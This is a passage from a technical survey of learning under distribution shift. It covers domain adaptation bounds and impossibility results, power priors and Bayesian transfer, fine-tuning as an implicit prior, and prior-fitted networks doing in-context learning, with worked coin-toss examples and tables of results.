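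J includes ordinary noise as well as shift. For the coin, always answering "heads" gives J = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The bound is then 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that someone with enough target labels to estimate J would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they reasonably assume that J is negligible because the same positive and negative words probably work for every product.

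Stavropoulos tightened this kind of bound in 2026. The usual approach fits the source as well as possible, and its guarantee adds the best achievable source error to J and the input discrepancy. Stavropoulos instead asks for a predictor h with a small *shift multiaccuracy error*, the largest value over classifiers f in the class of

(rate at which h and f disagree on target inputs) − (source error of f).

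This needs no target labels, and the target error of h is at most this quantity plus J. For the coin, random guessing has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0, so the bound improves from 1.2 to 0.7, all of which is J. The true error is 0.5. The framework also lets a learner refuse to predict when the inputs have shifted too far. But the learner must predict when source and target inputs have the same distribution, as they do for the coin, so the option to refuse doesn't protect against a purely conditional shift.

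### What no learner can do without target labels

Assuming covariate shift does not by itself guarantee transfer. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with a construction in which the source inputs lie on the odd points of a fine grid, the target inputs lie on the even points, and every source label is 0. No input occurs in both distributions, so any labelling of the even points is consistent with covariate shift. A simple threshold classifier can hardly distinguish the two sets of inputs.

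As in the earlier two-worlds proof, the learner sees the same data whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1, and its errors in the two cases add up to 1. So for every learner, however large its samples, one of the two labellings gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. This doesn't contradict K¹ ≤ M × K⁰, since M is infinite here. A matching result covers the case where a good shared classifier exists but the input distributions differ. A small input discrepancy and a small joint error are together enough for the guarantee, but neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift.

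Another of their examples concerns importance weighting. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The hypothesis class contains only thresholds, which output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it.

| Target labels between 0.9 and 1 | Target error, unweighted fit (cut-off 0.7) | Target error, weighted fit (cut-off 1) |
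|---|---|---|
| All 1 (covariate shift) | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 (conditional shift) | 0% | 100% |

The two rows have identical source data and target inputs. The ratio of target to source input density never exceeds 10, so a lack of overlap in the inputs isn't the problem. Weighting either succeeds completely or fails completely, and you need target labels to tell which.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

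### Conditional shift that leaves the best answer unchanged

Source labels can still be valuable if the analyst knows something about the direction of the change. Cai and Wei study yes/no outcomes when the inputs have nearly the same distribution in source and target. They assume that f_S(x) and f_T(x) are on the same side of ½ at every input, so the more likely label never changes, and that

|f_S(x) − ½| ≥ C × |f_T(x) − ½|^γ.

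This γ, the relative signal exponent, is unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter. A small γ means that the source labels are decisive wherever the target labels are. The crowd workers and experts in their earlier example fit the assumption if the crowd workers do better than guessing and find the same images hard as the experts do.

With n source examples, m target examples, d inputs and a smoothness β for f_T, the effective number of target examples is

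n^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + m.

For β = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 source examples, the source term is 10,000 when γ = 1, about 460 when γ = 2 and 100 when γ = 3. When γ = ½ it is about 215,000, because the source labels are then less noisy than the target labels. The excess error over the best classifier falls to zero as n grows, even if m = 0. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the same-side assumption provides information that would otherwise have to come from target labels.

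The source coin fails the assumption for every γ, because a probability of exactly 0.5 favors neither label. Suppose it landed heads 55% of the time instead. It would then take about 270 source tosses, or seven target tosses, to identify heads as the better guess with 95% confidence. Always guessing heads would give the lowest possible target error, 20%, but a model that predicts 0.55 would still have a K¹ of 0.138. So Cai and Wei's guarantee covers decisions between two labels but not the predicted probabilities, on which the KL loss and the free energy depend.

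Their classifier averages the labels of the nearest source and target neighbours with different weights. A second version does not require β or γ to be known. It adds neighbours until the evidence for one label passes a threshold, follows whichever of source or target has the stronger evidence when they disagree, and loses only a logarithmic factor. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extended the theory to the case where the source distribution is also smooth, and found that the form of the best rate depends on which of the two distributions is smoother.

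For numerical outcomes, transfer depends mainly on how much the source and target functions differ. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* shows that a source function rougher than the target function does no more harm than one that is equally smooth. If the difference is small enough and the rougher source has far more data than the target, combining the samples can give a much lower error than using either alone.

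Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible labels and uses held-out examples to make the set contain the true one at a chosen rate. This guarantee can fail when the relation of output to input changes. If the held-out coin lands heads 90% of the time and the target coin 80%, the set {heads} has 90% coverage on the held-out coin but only 80% on the target. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) proposes a weighted version that uses labelled examples from both distributions and guarantees coverage in the target.

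### How many target labels are enough

Choosing between finished checkpoints takes few labels if the shift is large. For models that predict heads with probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, four or more heads in seven target tosses are enough to rank all three correctly by likelihood, and the target coin gives that result 97% of the time.

A model fitted only to source tosses has a target loss near 0.193, however many tosses are used. Reducing that loss requires refitting the model to target data. With a flat prior and m target tosses only, the expected loss of the posterior predictive is 0.127 for m = 1 and 0.036 for m = 10, and it falls approximately as 1/(2m) for large m.

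Source data help less as the shift grows. Suppose the analyst knows the source probability exactly and averages it, with some weight, with the frequency of heads in m target tosses. Let b be the gap between the source and target probabilities, and σ² the variance of a single target toss. With the best weight, the average has the same expected squared error as the frequency of heads in m + σ²/b² target tosses. For the coin, σ²/b² = 0.16/0.09, so even unlimited source data add only as much as about 1.8 target tosses. If the target probability were 0.52 instead of 0.8, they would add as much as about 620.

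Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derive a similar threshold for classifiers. They minimise a weighted sum of source and target error and choose the weight that gives the lowest bound. Once the number of target labels reaches d/A², the best weight on the source is zero, even with unlimited source data. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of classifiers is, and A is the total divergence, which includes J. For their product reviews, with d = 1,601 and A set to 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labels. The exact figure means little, since the bounds were too loose to predict the actual errors. In the experiments, though, more target labels favoured a higher weight on the target, and the weight chosen from the bound gave low test error.

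A depends on J, so the analyst has to estimate J from the same few target labels. Feng and Tian propose a rule that pools all the data when the estimated divergence is below a constant times √(d/m), and otherwise uses only the target data. The estimate is uncertain by about √(d/m), so the rule can miss a small shift. But they show that a shift that small adds no more error than sampling does in a target-only fit, so the rule does no worse than ignoring the source, up to a constant factor.

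## Using the source posterior as the prior for the target task

Feng and Tian's rule either pools the source and target data or ignores the source. A Bayesian can take a middle course by using the source posterior as the prior for the target task and updating it on the target labels. Whether this helps depends largely on how concentrated the source posterior is.

### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

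Call the source data S and the target data T. Applying Bayes' rule twice gives

p(w|S, T) = p(T|w) p(w|S) / p(T|S).

Using the source posterior p(w|S) as the prior for the target task gives the same result as fitting both datasets at once. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) states that this requires the source data to carry no further information about the target data once w is known. In practice, the same value of w must have produced both datasets.

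The coin breaks this condition. Suppose 1,000 source tosses give 500 heads and 100 target tosses give 80. Starting from a flat prior, the source posterior is a narrow bell around 0.5, and after the target tosses its mean is (1 + 500 + 80)/(2 + 1,000 + 100) = 0.527. Without the source data, the mean would be 81/102 = 0.794. The combined posterior has a standard deviation of 0.015, so the true value of 0.8 is about 18 standard deviations from its mean. Raising the estimate to 0.75 would take about 5,000 target tosses, compared with 10 from a flat prior. This is negative transfer, which *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) describes as doing worse with the source than with the target data alone.

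Covariate shift can cause the same failure if the model is misspecified. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², 10,000 source examples concentrate the posterior around y = 4. Adding 100 target examples moves it only to about y = 3.98, though those examples alone would give roughly y = 2x.

Kessler and colleagues give an example with Gaussian data whose mean jumps from −1 to 1 halfway through. Exact updating ends near 0, which is wrong for both halves. They also tried sequential updating on small neural networks, sampling each posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the samples to serve as the next prior. A network trained on all five tasks together got every test case right, but the sequential version forgot earlier tasks. They attribute the forgetting to the mixture, which gave no probability to regions of weight space that the next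 task needed. So a network's posterior can be a poor prior even when one set of weights suits every task.

### How many target tosses the source is worth

Suppose the analyst knows the source rate p₀ exactly and gives it the weight of s imaginary tosses. After m target tosses with a frequency of heads f, the estimate is (s p₀ + m f)/(s + m). If the target rate differs from p₀ by δ, the estimate is off by sδ/(s + m) on average, and its variance is mv/(s + m)², where v is the variance of one target toss. The mean squared error is therefore

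(s²δ² + mv) / (s + m)².

Its derivative with respect to s is 2m(sδ² − v)/(s + m)³, which is negative below s = v/δ² and positive above it, so the best prior strength is v/δ² for any m. This is 0.2475/0.0025 = 99 tosses for a shift from 0.50 to 0.55, and 1.8 tosses for a shift from 0.50 to 0.80, as in the previous section.

The next table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error, in percentage points) after 100 target tosses.

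| True target rate | No prior | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 15.1 | 27.3 |

A weak prior (s = 10) changes the error by at most half a point in any row, while a strong one can reduce it by 4.5 points or increase it by 23.

If δ is no larger than √(v/m), the standard error of the target-only estimate, a prior of any strength reduces the error. For larger shifts, the prior reduces the error only if s is below 2vm/(mδ² − v), which falls towards twice the best strength as m grows. A prior that reduces the error when there are few target labels can therefore increase it when there are more. With a target rate of 0.55 and s = 1,000, this change happens at about 120 target tosses.

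### The power prior

Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior in 2000 for clinical trials that draw on earlier patients. It raises the source likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for the target ∝ p(S|w)^a₀ × p(w).

In a power prior, the source has no influence when a₀ = 0, and the source posterior is used unchanged as the prior when a₀ = 1. For values in between, *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the prior's effective sample size as roughly a₀ times the number of source examples. Unlike importance weighting, the power prior discounts all source examples equally.

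According to *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022), analysts set the power parameter a₀ by expert opinion, by a criterion that reflects conflict between the source and target data, or by giving a₀ its own prior. *ANPP* (2024) adds guide values from hierarchical models.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives a formula. Let d be the number of parameters, n₀ the number of source examples, and κ the average of KL(r⁰ ‖ r¹), the divergence between the true source and target conditionals, over the source inputs. The discount that minimises the total log loss over a long run of target predictions is

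a₀ = d / (2n₀κ + d).

The number of borrowed examples, a₀n₀, is then at most d/(2κ). For the coin, this cap is 99.5 tosses for a shift to 0.55 and 2.2 for a shift to 0.80. For small shifts, κ is about δ²/(2v), so the cap approximately agrees with v/δ².

Reznik checked the formula by exact calculation with 1,000 source tosses and 4,096 tosses of a fair target coin. The column for ignoring the source comes from the standard large-sample formula.

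| Source rate | Best number of borrowed tosses | Total excess loss, best discount | Ignoring the source | Full borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 67.4 |
| 0.40 | 24 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| 0.45 | 90 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The best discount reduces log loss by at most 2 units here, while full borrowing can increase it by more than 60. Reznik argues that an order-of-magnitude estimate of κ is good enough because the optimum is flat. But by the paper's formula, borrowing ten times too little adds 0.7 units of loss per parameter, while borrowing ten times too much adds 3.3.

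Discounting the whole source dataset is better than keeping a small subset at full weight. a₀ can stay fixed as target data arrive, because ordinary updating already reduces the source's influence at the right rate. Keeping a₀ fixed is consistent with the derivation above, where the best s did not depend on m.

### Letting the data choose the discount

When a₀ is unknown, the natural Bayesian approach is to give it its own prior. The normalizing constant of the power prior then depends on a₀ and has to stay in the formula, so statisticians call this version the normalized power prior. For most models, the constant requires a numerical approximation.

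Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved for generalized linear models that, as the data grow, the posterior of the discounting parameter a₀ converges to zero if source and target differ at all, but does not concentrate at one even if they agree perfectly. The title of *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) states the second result. For example, with a flat prior on a₀ and 500 heads in 1,000 source tosses, the posterior mean of a₀ is about 0.009 (equivalent to nine source tosses) if 80 of 100 target tosses are heads, and only about 0.53 if 50 are.

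Neither result is as bad as it sounds. Reznik points out that a₀ should go to zero as n₀ grows, because the number of borrowed examples stays finite. a₀ does fall short of one, which causes a loss, but for a₀ = 0.53 the formula gives a total loss of 0.08 units over all target predictions.

Other methods discount the source data separately for each coefficient or patient. Chen and colleagues describe hierarchical models, which let each coefficient differ between source and target by its own amount, and a mixture model that estimates whether each earlier patient resembles the current ones. These methods make sense when only part of the relation has changed.

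They also describe a robust prior that mixes a source-based prior with a vague one and lets the target data reweight the two. The mixture protects well against a large conflict between source and target, but much less against a small one. If the source coin's posterior and a flat prior start with equal weights, 80 heads in 100 target tosses reduce the source posterior's weight to less than one in a million. With 55 heads, its weight is still about 83%, although the 1,000 source tosses should count as only about 90.

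### Rescaled posteriors for neural networks

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022), brought the idea to large image networks in three steps:

1. Run SWAG for a few extra epochs from a pretrained checkpoint, which gives a Gaussian over the weights with mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. Multiply Σ by a factor λ of at least 1, and choose λ on held-out target data.
3. Use the result as the prior for the feature-extracting part of the network, put a plain Gaussian prior on the new output layer, and either find the MAP estimate or average predictions over posterior samples.

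Raising a Gaussian to the power a₀ multiplies its covariance by 1/a₀, so λ corresponds to 1/a₀ in the power prior. On CIFAR-10, setting λ too small reduced accuracy much more than setting it too large. A covariance with a few dominant directions performed better than one with equal variances, and averaging over samples performed better than using a single solution. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported 27% error for the MAP version and 36% for standard fine-tuning.

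Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (*Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, 2024) repeated the comparison, tuning every method with equal care, and got about 19% error from standard fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training sets.

| Target task and number of training images | Standard fine-tuning | Prior centred on μ, equal variances | Prior centred on μ, covariance λΣ |
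|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Pets, 37 | 17.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Pets, 370 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| Flowers, 510 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Aircraft, 1,000 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |

The gain is large for aircraft, small for CIFAR-10 and pets, and absent for flowers. For aircraft, the simple prior does as well as the one with a learned covariance, so most of the benefit there comes from pulling the weights towards μ. Harvey and colleagues also found that the original code scaled one part of the covariance by λ² instead of λ, though their best guess is that tuning explains the difference. They did not retest the averaged predictions.

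With one image per class, the informative priors usually did worse than standard fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the pets experiment left only about seven images for choosing the settings, including λ. A discount chosen from so few images is mostly noise, and a prior that is too tight hurts more than one that is too wide.

### Fine-tuning as a prior nobody wrote down

Standard fine-tuning starts from the source weights and has no term that keeps the network near them, but the starting point still acts like a prior if training stops early. Suppose the coin's estimate starts at 0.5 and is updated by gradient descent on the squared error of 100 target tosses with 80 heads. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate after t steps is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.99^t. After 100 steps it is 0.69, the same as with a prior worth 58 tosses. After 400 steps it is 0.795, the same as with a prior worth about 1.8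 tosses, which is almost exactly the best strength. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine how much the source estimate is discounted.

If training runs until the loss stops falling, the starting value of this one-parameter model does not affect the result. The starting point does matter in a large network, because many weight settings fit the target data equally well and training tends to end at one near the start. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues still regard initialization as a very limited way to carry over information from the source data, so they added an explicit prior.

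Wu, Zou and colleagues, in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2022), worked out how much pretraining is worth when the true coefficients are the same in source and target. They trained by stochastic gradient descent, first on source examples and then on target examples. For a large class of problems, about N² source examples with no target data do as well as N target examples. More precisely, up to logarithms and with a bounded ratio of signal to noise, it is enough to have

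N² × 4A / (αE)

source examples. A is the largest ratio of target variance to source variance among the directions in which the target inputs vary most, E is the effective number of parameters, and α is a constant, equal to 3 for Gaussian inputs. N² is a sufficient number and can be far more than necessary. If source and target inputs had the same distribution, N would do.

The result fails when A is large, meaning the source hardly varies in a direction that matters in the target. In the counterexample, the source variance in the target's main direction is ε². Reaching an error of ε takes at least about ε^(−1.5) examples when training on the target alone or ε^(−2) when training on the source alone, but only about 1/ε of each, up to logarithms, when training on both. The source examples determine one coefficient, and training on the target with a small learning rate determines the other without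 disturbing the first. With every constant set to 1, the logarithms cancel the saving until ε is below about 0.0001, so the saving is possible but should not be expected with ordinary sample sizes.

In simulations with 200 inputs, Wu and colleagues misaligned the source and target distributions by reversing the order of the k largest source variances. With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on the target. With k = 10, pretraining alone did worse, but a small amount of fine-tuning made up the difference. With k = 20, fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training from scratch. They left open the case in which the coefficients differ between source and target.

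### How task similarity sets the gain

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, do let the relation between inputs and outputs change. In their simplest model, a two-layer linear network learns the source task from unlimited data, and then only its output layer learns the target task. The true coefficients of the two tasks point in directions with alignment a, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If ν is the number of target examples per input variable (below 1) and χ measures how strongly pretraining reshaped the features, their formula for the target loss simplifies to

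(1 − ν) × [1 − a² × (1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)].

Training from scratch gives 1 − ν, which is 0.80 at ν = 0.2. With χ = 10, pretraining lowers this to 0.74 at alignment a = 0.3, 0.62 at a = 0.5 and 0.22 at a = 0.9. The gain grows with the square of the alignment, so a loosely related source helps little.

Because a is squared, a source task with every sign reversed is as useful as an identical one. The network carries over only which combination of inputs matters, and the new output layer learns the sign from target data. A source posterior used as the prior also carries over the sign, so a reversed source would be about the worst possible choice. When the relation between inputs and outputs may have changed, it is safer to put a tight prior on the features and a vague one on the output layer, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did.

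The formula never predicts harm from pretraining, but it assumes unlimited source data. Lauditi and colleagues find that when source data is limited, pretraining can fit noise into the features and cause negative transfer.

The signs of the pretrained weights do matter when every layer starts from its pretrained value. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies regression in which only a few inputs matter. If the pretrained weights are clean and have the correct signs, fine-tuning needs about as few target examples as a weighted Lasso, a penalised regression whose user knows from the source which inputs to favour.

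### Choosing the discount from few target labels

The best prior strength, v/δ², depends on the unknown shift, but the target labels give an estimate of δ². The estimate is the average product of residuals from different examples, where a residual is the target label minus the source model's prediction. Label noise is independent across examples, so it cancels on average and leaves δ². For 80 heads in 100 tosses and a source prediction of 0.5, the residuals sum to 30 and their squares sum to 25, so the estimate is (30² − 25)/(100 × 99) = 0.088. This is close to the true 0.09 and gives a prior strength of 1.8 tosses. If the estimate is zero or negative, there is no evidence of a shift in the labels, and the prior can stay tight.

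*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) applies this idea to language models. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small low-rank correction to them, and the prior's width sets how large a correction is plausible. For pairs of examples, the method compares the product of their residuals with how similarly the two examples respond to a change in the weights. One pass over the target data gives the width before fine-tuning. This takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the fine-tuning.

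The method was tested on RoBERTa-large with four text classification tasks and 64 to 4,096 examples. Its predictions had a lower log loss than the MAP solution in all 46 runs, and a lower one than the width chosen by marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Accuracy matched the MAP solution, so only the predicted probabilities improved. Searching for the width on held-out labels reduced log loss by a further 0.03 to 0.09. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the necessary correction is small. When the correction is large, the estimated prior is too narrow, which is more harmful than a prior that is too wide.

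*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) instead learns λ during fine-tuning. For a prior with equal variances, each update sets λ to the average squared distance the weights have moved from μ, plus the variance of the approximate posterior, so the prior widens when the target data move the weights far from μ. The standard variational objective, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, fails here because the network has far more weights than examples. It reached only 28.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, and multiplying the data term by the ratio of weights to examples raised that to 87.3%. The procedure took about 2 hours, compared with 88 for a grid search of comparable accuracy. However, the multiplier in effect counts each example many times, so the width of the resulting posterior is not a reliable measure of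 uncertainty.

With very few labels, any estimate of the shift is unreliable. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) therefore gives less weight to the evidence about each source's relevance when target data are scarce, so a prior judgement of relevance counts for more.

A direct way to check whether the source helps is to split the target labels in half, fit with and without the source on one half, score both fits on the other, then swap the halves and repeat. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) uses this as a final check and drops the source if it doesn't improve the predictive score.

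Passing a test for shift is weaker evidence than failing one. If the source rate is known to be 0.50 and the target rate is 0.55, a prior worth 1,000 tosses begins to make the estimate worse than ignoring the source after about 120 target tosses, but a 5% significance test needs about 620 to detect the shift 80% of the time. Between those numbers, an analyst who uses the full prior until a test detects the shift will usually do worse than one who ignores the source. Discounting the prior limits the damage before the shift can be detected.

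Several signs suggest that the source is hurting:

- The target labels are improbable under the source posterior's own predictions. For the coin, 80 heads in 100 is 5.7 standard deviations above what the source posterior predicts.
- The posterior is narrow and excludes the target-only estimate.
- Each new batch of labels moves the estimate in the same direction.
- The search for λ picks the largest value on offer.

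In the last case, the search range should be wider, or the source posterior should be dropped as a prior.

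## Networks trained to produce posterior predictions

In the previous section, a Bayesian user learned a posterior from one source task and updated it on the target. A developer can instead train a network to do the updating by pretraining it on a very large number of small tasks. A user later gives the network a few examples from a new task (the context) and an input whose output is unknown (the query), and it returns a prediction without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, which large language models do with text. Prior-fitted networks (PFNs) do it with numerical data, usually after pretraining on synthetic tasks.

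### Why the ideal network is Bayesian

Suppose each pretraining task is a coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the next toss from the previous ones. Among training sequences that begin with two heads, the third toss is heads three quarters of the time on average. After two heads, the prediction with the lowest average log loss is therefore 3/4, which is also the posterior predictive probability under a uniform prior.

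The argument works for any collection of tasks. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, show that for any predictor q,

log loss of q − log loss of the posterior predictive = average of KL(posterior predictive ‖ q),

where every average is over pretraining tasks, contexts and queries. The right-hand side is zero only if q equals the posterior predictive. The prior is the pretraining distribution over tasks, so a developer who chooses the training tasks also chooses a prior. For TabPFN, the best-known PFN, each task is a synthetic table from a random structural causal model, a graph in which each variable depends on its parents and some noise.

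The target can now differ from pretraining in three ways:

- The task is one that pretraining included only rarely.
- The relation of output to input is familiar, but the inputs come from a new distribution.
- No pretraining task had the relation.

If a coin's probability of heads changes from 0.5 to 0.8, this is a conditional shift for a model fitted to the earlier tosses, but the changed coin is an ordinary new task for a network pretrained on coins of every rate. With ten tosses of the changed coin in the context, the ideal network's expected loss falls to 0.036, the figure given earlier for a flat prior. But if the context contains only tosses from before the change, the network has no evidence that the coin has changed.

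### A wrong prior and a poor imitation

Suppose a task is a single number θ, pretraining draws θ from a standard normal distribution, and the context holds n measurements of θ with noise variance 1. If the measurements average 10, the exact posterior mean is 10n/(n + 1), which is 9.09 after ten measurements and 9.90 after 100. The examples can correct a prior this wrong as long as its density around the true task isn't zero.

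A trained network only approximates the exact posterior, and the training loss measures its error only on contexts that occur in pretraining. Contexts that average 10 almost never occur there, so the pretraining loss would be the same whether the network's output for them approached 10 as the context grew or leveled off at 4. More examples may therefore not correct this second kind of error, which Hülskamp and colleagues call amortization error.

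They measured it for a prior simple enough to allow a check, in which a small neural network with random weights turns four inputs into a yes/no outcome. Their reference was the posterior predictive from 24 long sampling runs per task. On tasks from the pretraining distribution, the PFN came very close to the reference. The remaining error was concentrated in a few inputs near the boundary between the two classes. With at least 1,024 context examples, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of it. As the number of context examples grew, the PFN's error shrank more slowly than that of a single sampling run. It was 1.7 times as large with 64 examples and 5.5 times as large with 4,096.

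Exact updating normally makes the prior matter less as data arrive, but this may not hold for a trained network. *SelectPFN* (2026) cites a result by Melnychuk and colleagues that data need not remove the influence of a PFN's prior.

### A density ratio over tasks

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the error on new tasks with the density-ratio argument used earlier for inputs. Let π be the pretraining density over tasks, τ the target density, and L(θ) the network's average loss on task θ, which must again be non-negative. Then

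target error ≤ M × pretraining error,

where M is the largest value of τ(θ)/π(θ). The coin that broke Munn and Wei's general inequality doesn't break this one, because L(θ) is the same function in pretraining and in the target, and only the frequencies of the tasks change.

The same reasoning separately bounds the imitation error, which is the network's average KL divergence from the exact pretraining posterior predictive. Any context-query pair is at most M times as likely under the target tasks as under the pretraining tasks, so this error on the target tasks is at most M times its value in pretraining.

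Take target tasks distributed as N(3, 0.5²), a normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. If pretraining used a standard normal, the formula for two Gaussians gives M = 2 × exp(6), about 807. A Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has much heavier tails. Its density is 0.368/(1 + θ²/3)², so the ratio is

2.17 × exp(−2(θ − 3)²) × (1 + θ²/3)²,

which peaks near θ = 3.24 at about 39.

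The comparison overstates the benefit of the heavy tail, because this Student t has variance 3 and the standard normal has variance 1. The table also includes comparisons with equal variances and with a target twice as far away.

| Pretraining distribution | Variance | M, target mean 3 | M, target mean 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 807 | 53 billion |
| Student t, rescaled | 1 | 148 | 1,800 |
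| Normal | 3 | 18 | 2,400 |
| Student t | 3 | 39 | 384 |

For the nearer target, a wide normal has an even lower M than the Student t. The Student t, with its heavy tail, is the better choice when the target is far away or its distance is unknown.

The bound soon becomes useless as a numerical guarantee. If a task's eight independent parameters all shift from the standard normal used in pretraining to N(3, 0.5²), M is about 10²³. If the target is a normal distribution with the same variance as in pretraining but a different mean, M is infinite.

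### What heavy-tailed pretraining gains and costs

Azizian and Hasan also study how fast an exact Bayesian identifies a new task θ* from T examples. They measure the distance between the tasks that the posterior favours and the true one with a Rényi divergence per example, a relative of KL divergence. On average, it is at most

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × log(1/π(θ*)) / T + a term of order log T / T,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, selects the divergence, and the last term hardly depends on the prior. A rare task therefore costs only the logarithm of its rarity, and the cost shrinks as the context grows. The next table gives log(1/π(θ*)) for a normal and a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, both with variance 1.

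| True task θ* | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The normal has the lower loss for tasks between about 0.6 and 2.8 standard deviations from the centre, and the Student t has a much lower loss for tasks far from the centre.

Heavy tails are a disadvantage when there are few pretraining tasks, as opposed to few examples in the context. With N pretraining tasks, the gap between the loss on those tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution shrinks like 1/√N. Azizian and Hasan's bound, which may fail with a small probability δ, also contains a factor δ^(−1/q), where q is the number of finite moments of the task distribution. At δ = 1%, this factor is 10 for 3 degrees of freedom (q = 2) and 1.7 for 10 degrees of freedom (q = 9), ignoring other constants that depend on q.

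They tested both predictions on transformers. Each task was a linear regression with eight weights, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a context of 64 points. The weights came from Student t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom or from a normal distribution, all with variance 1. When each training step used a new task, pretraining on the normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts, and pretraining on the heavy-tailed distributions gave lower errors for large ones. The heavy-tailed networks lost that advantage when the number of pretraining tasks was small.

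In a second setting, predicting the next step of a random process that keeps returning to its mean, heavy tails helped under shift and barely hurt performance on familiar tasks. A third setting tested dependence within the sequence. According to the theory, this dependence also raises the number of tasks needed. Cutting the pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when past values had a strong influence, but barely changed it when their influence was weak.

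These experiments support the practical advice more than the Bayesian explanation of it. After 64 examples, the shift would barely affect exact Bayesian inference with the normal prior. If all eight weights moved by 3, the prior would add about 0.001 to an error of roughly 0.04. Azizian and Hasan's ridge regression baseline, which has the same form as that exact solution, did equally well at every shift. The transformers did not, and longer contexts helped them less as the shift grew, when they would help exact Bayesian inference more. So the heavy-tailed networks probably did better under shift because pretraining had exposed them to more extreme contexts, which reduced the imitation error.

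The ratio M doesn't reliably predict which network will do better. Azizian and Hasan widened a normal pretraining distribution, which lowers M for distant tasks, but results got worse on familiar tasks and didn't change on shifted ones. Reweighting the pretraining tasks to spread them evenly over their range slightly improved results for large shifts.

### Relations that no pretraining task had

If the prior gives a task zero density, M is infinite and exact Bayesian inference cannot find the task, but a trained network sometimes can. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs, with 50 examples in each context. The weight vectors all had length 1, and in training they lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They then tested the networks on weight vectors at every angle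 up to 180°.

When φ was below about 120°, the networks did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well at every angle, including directions that pretraining had excluded. When the outputs had noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

An exact Bayesian predictor with the same prior would fail on the excluded directions, because given enough examples its posterior concentrates on the nearest allowed task. For a test direction at 175° and φ = 120°, that task is 55° away and has a squared error of 2 − 2cos 55°, or 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Here the network extrapolates because it does not match the exact posterior.

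The excluded region was smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere and a cap of 135° about 99%. But networks trained with φ as low as 45°, where the cap covers under 1% of the sphere, already did better on excluded directions than the exact Bayesian. They also handled weight vectors shorter than any in pretraining.

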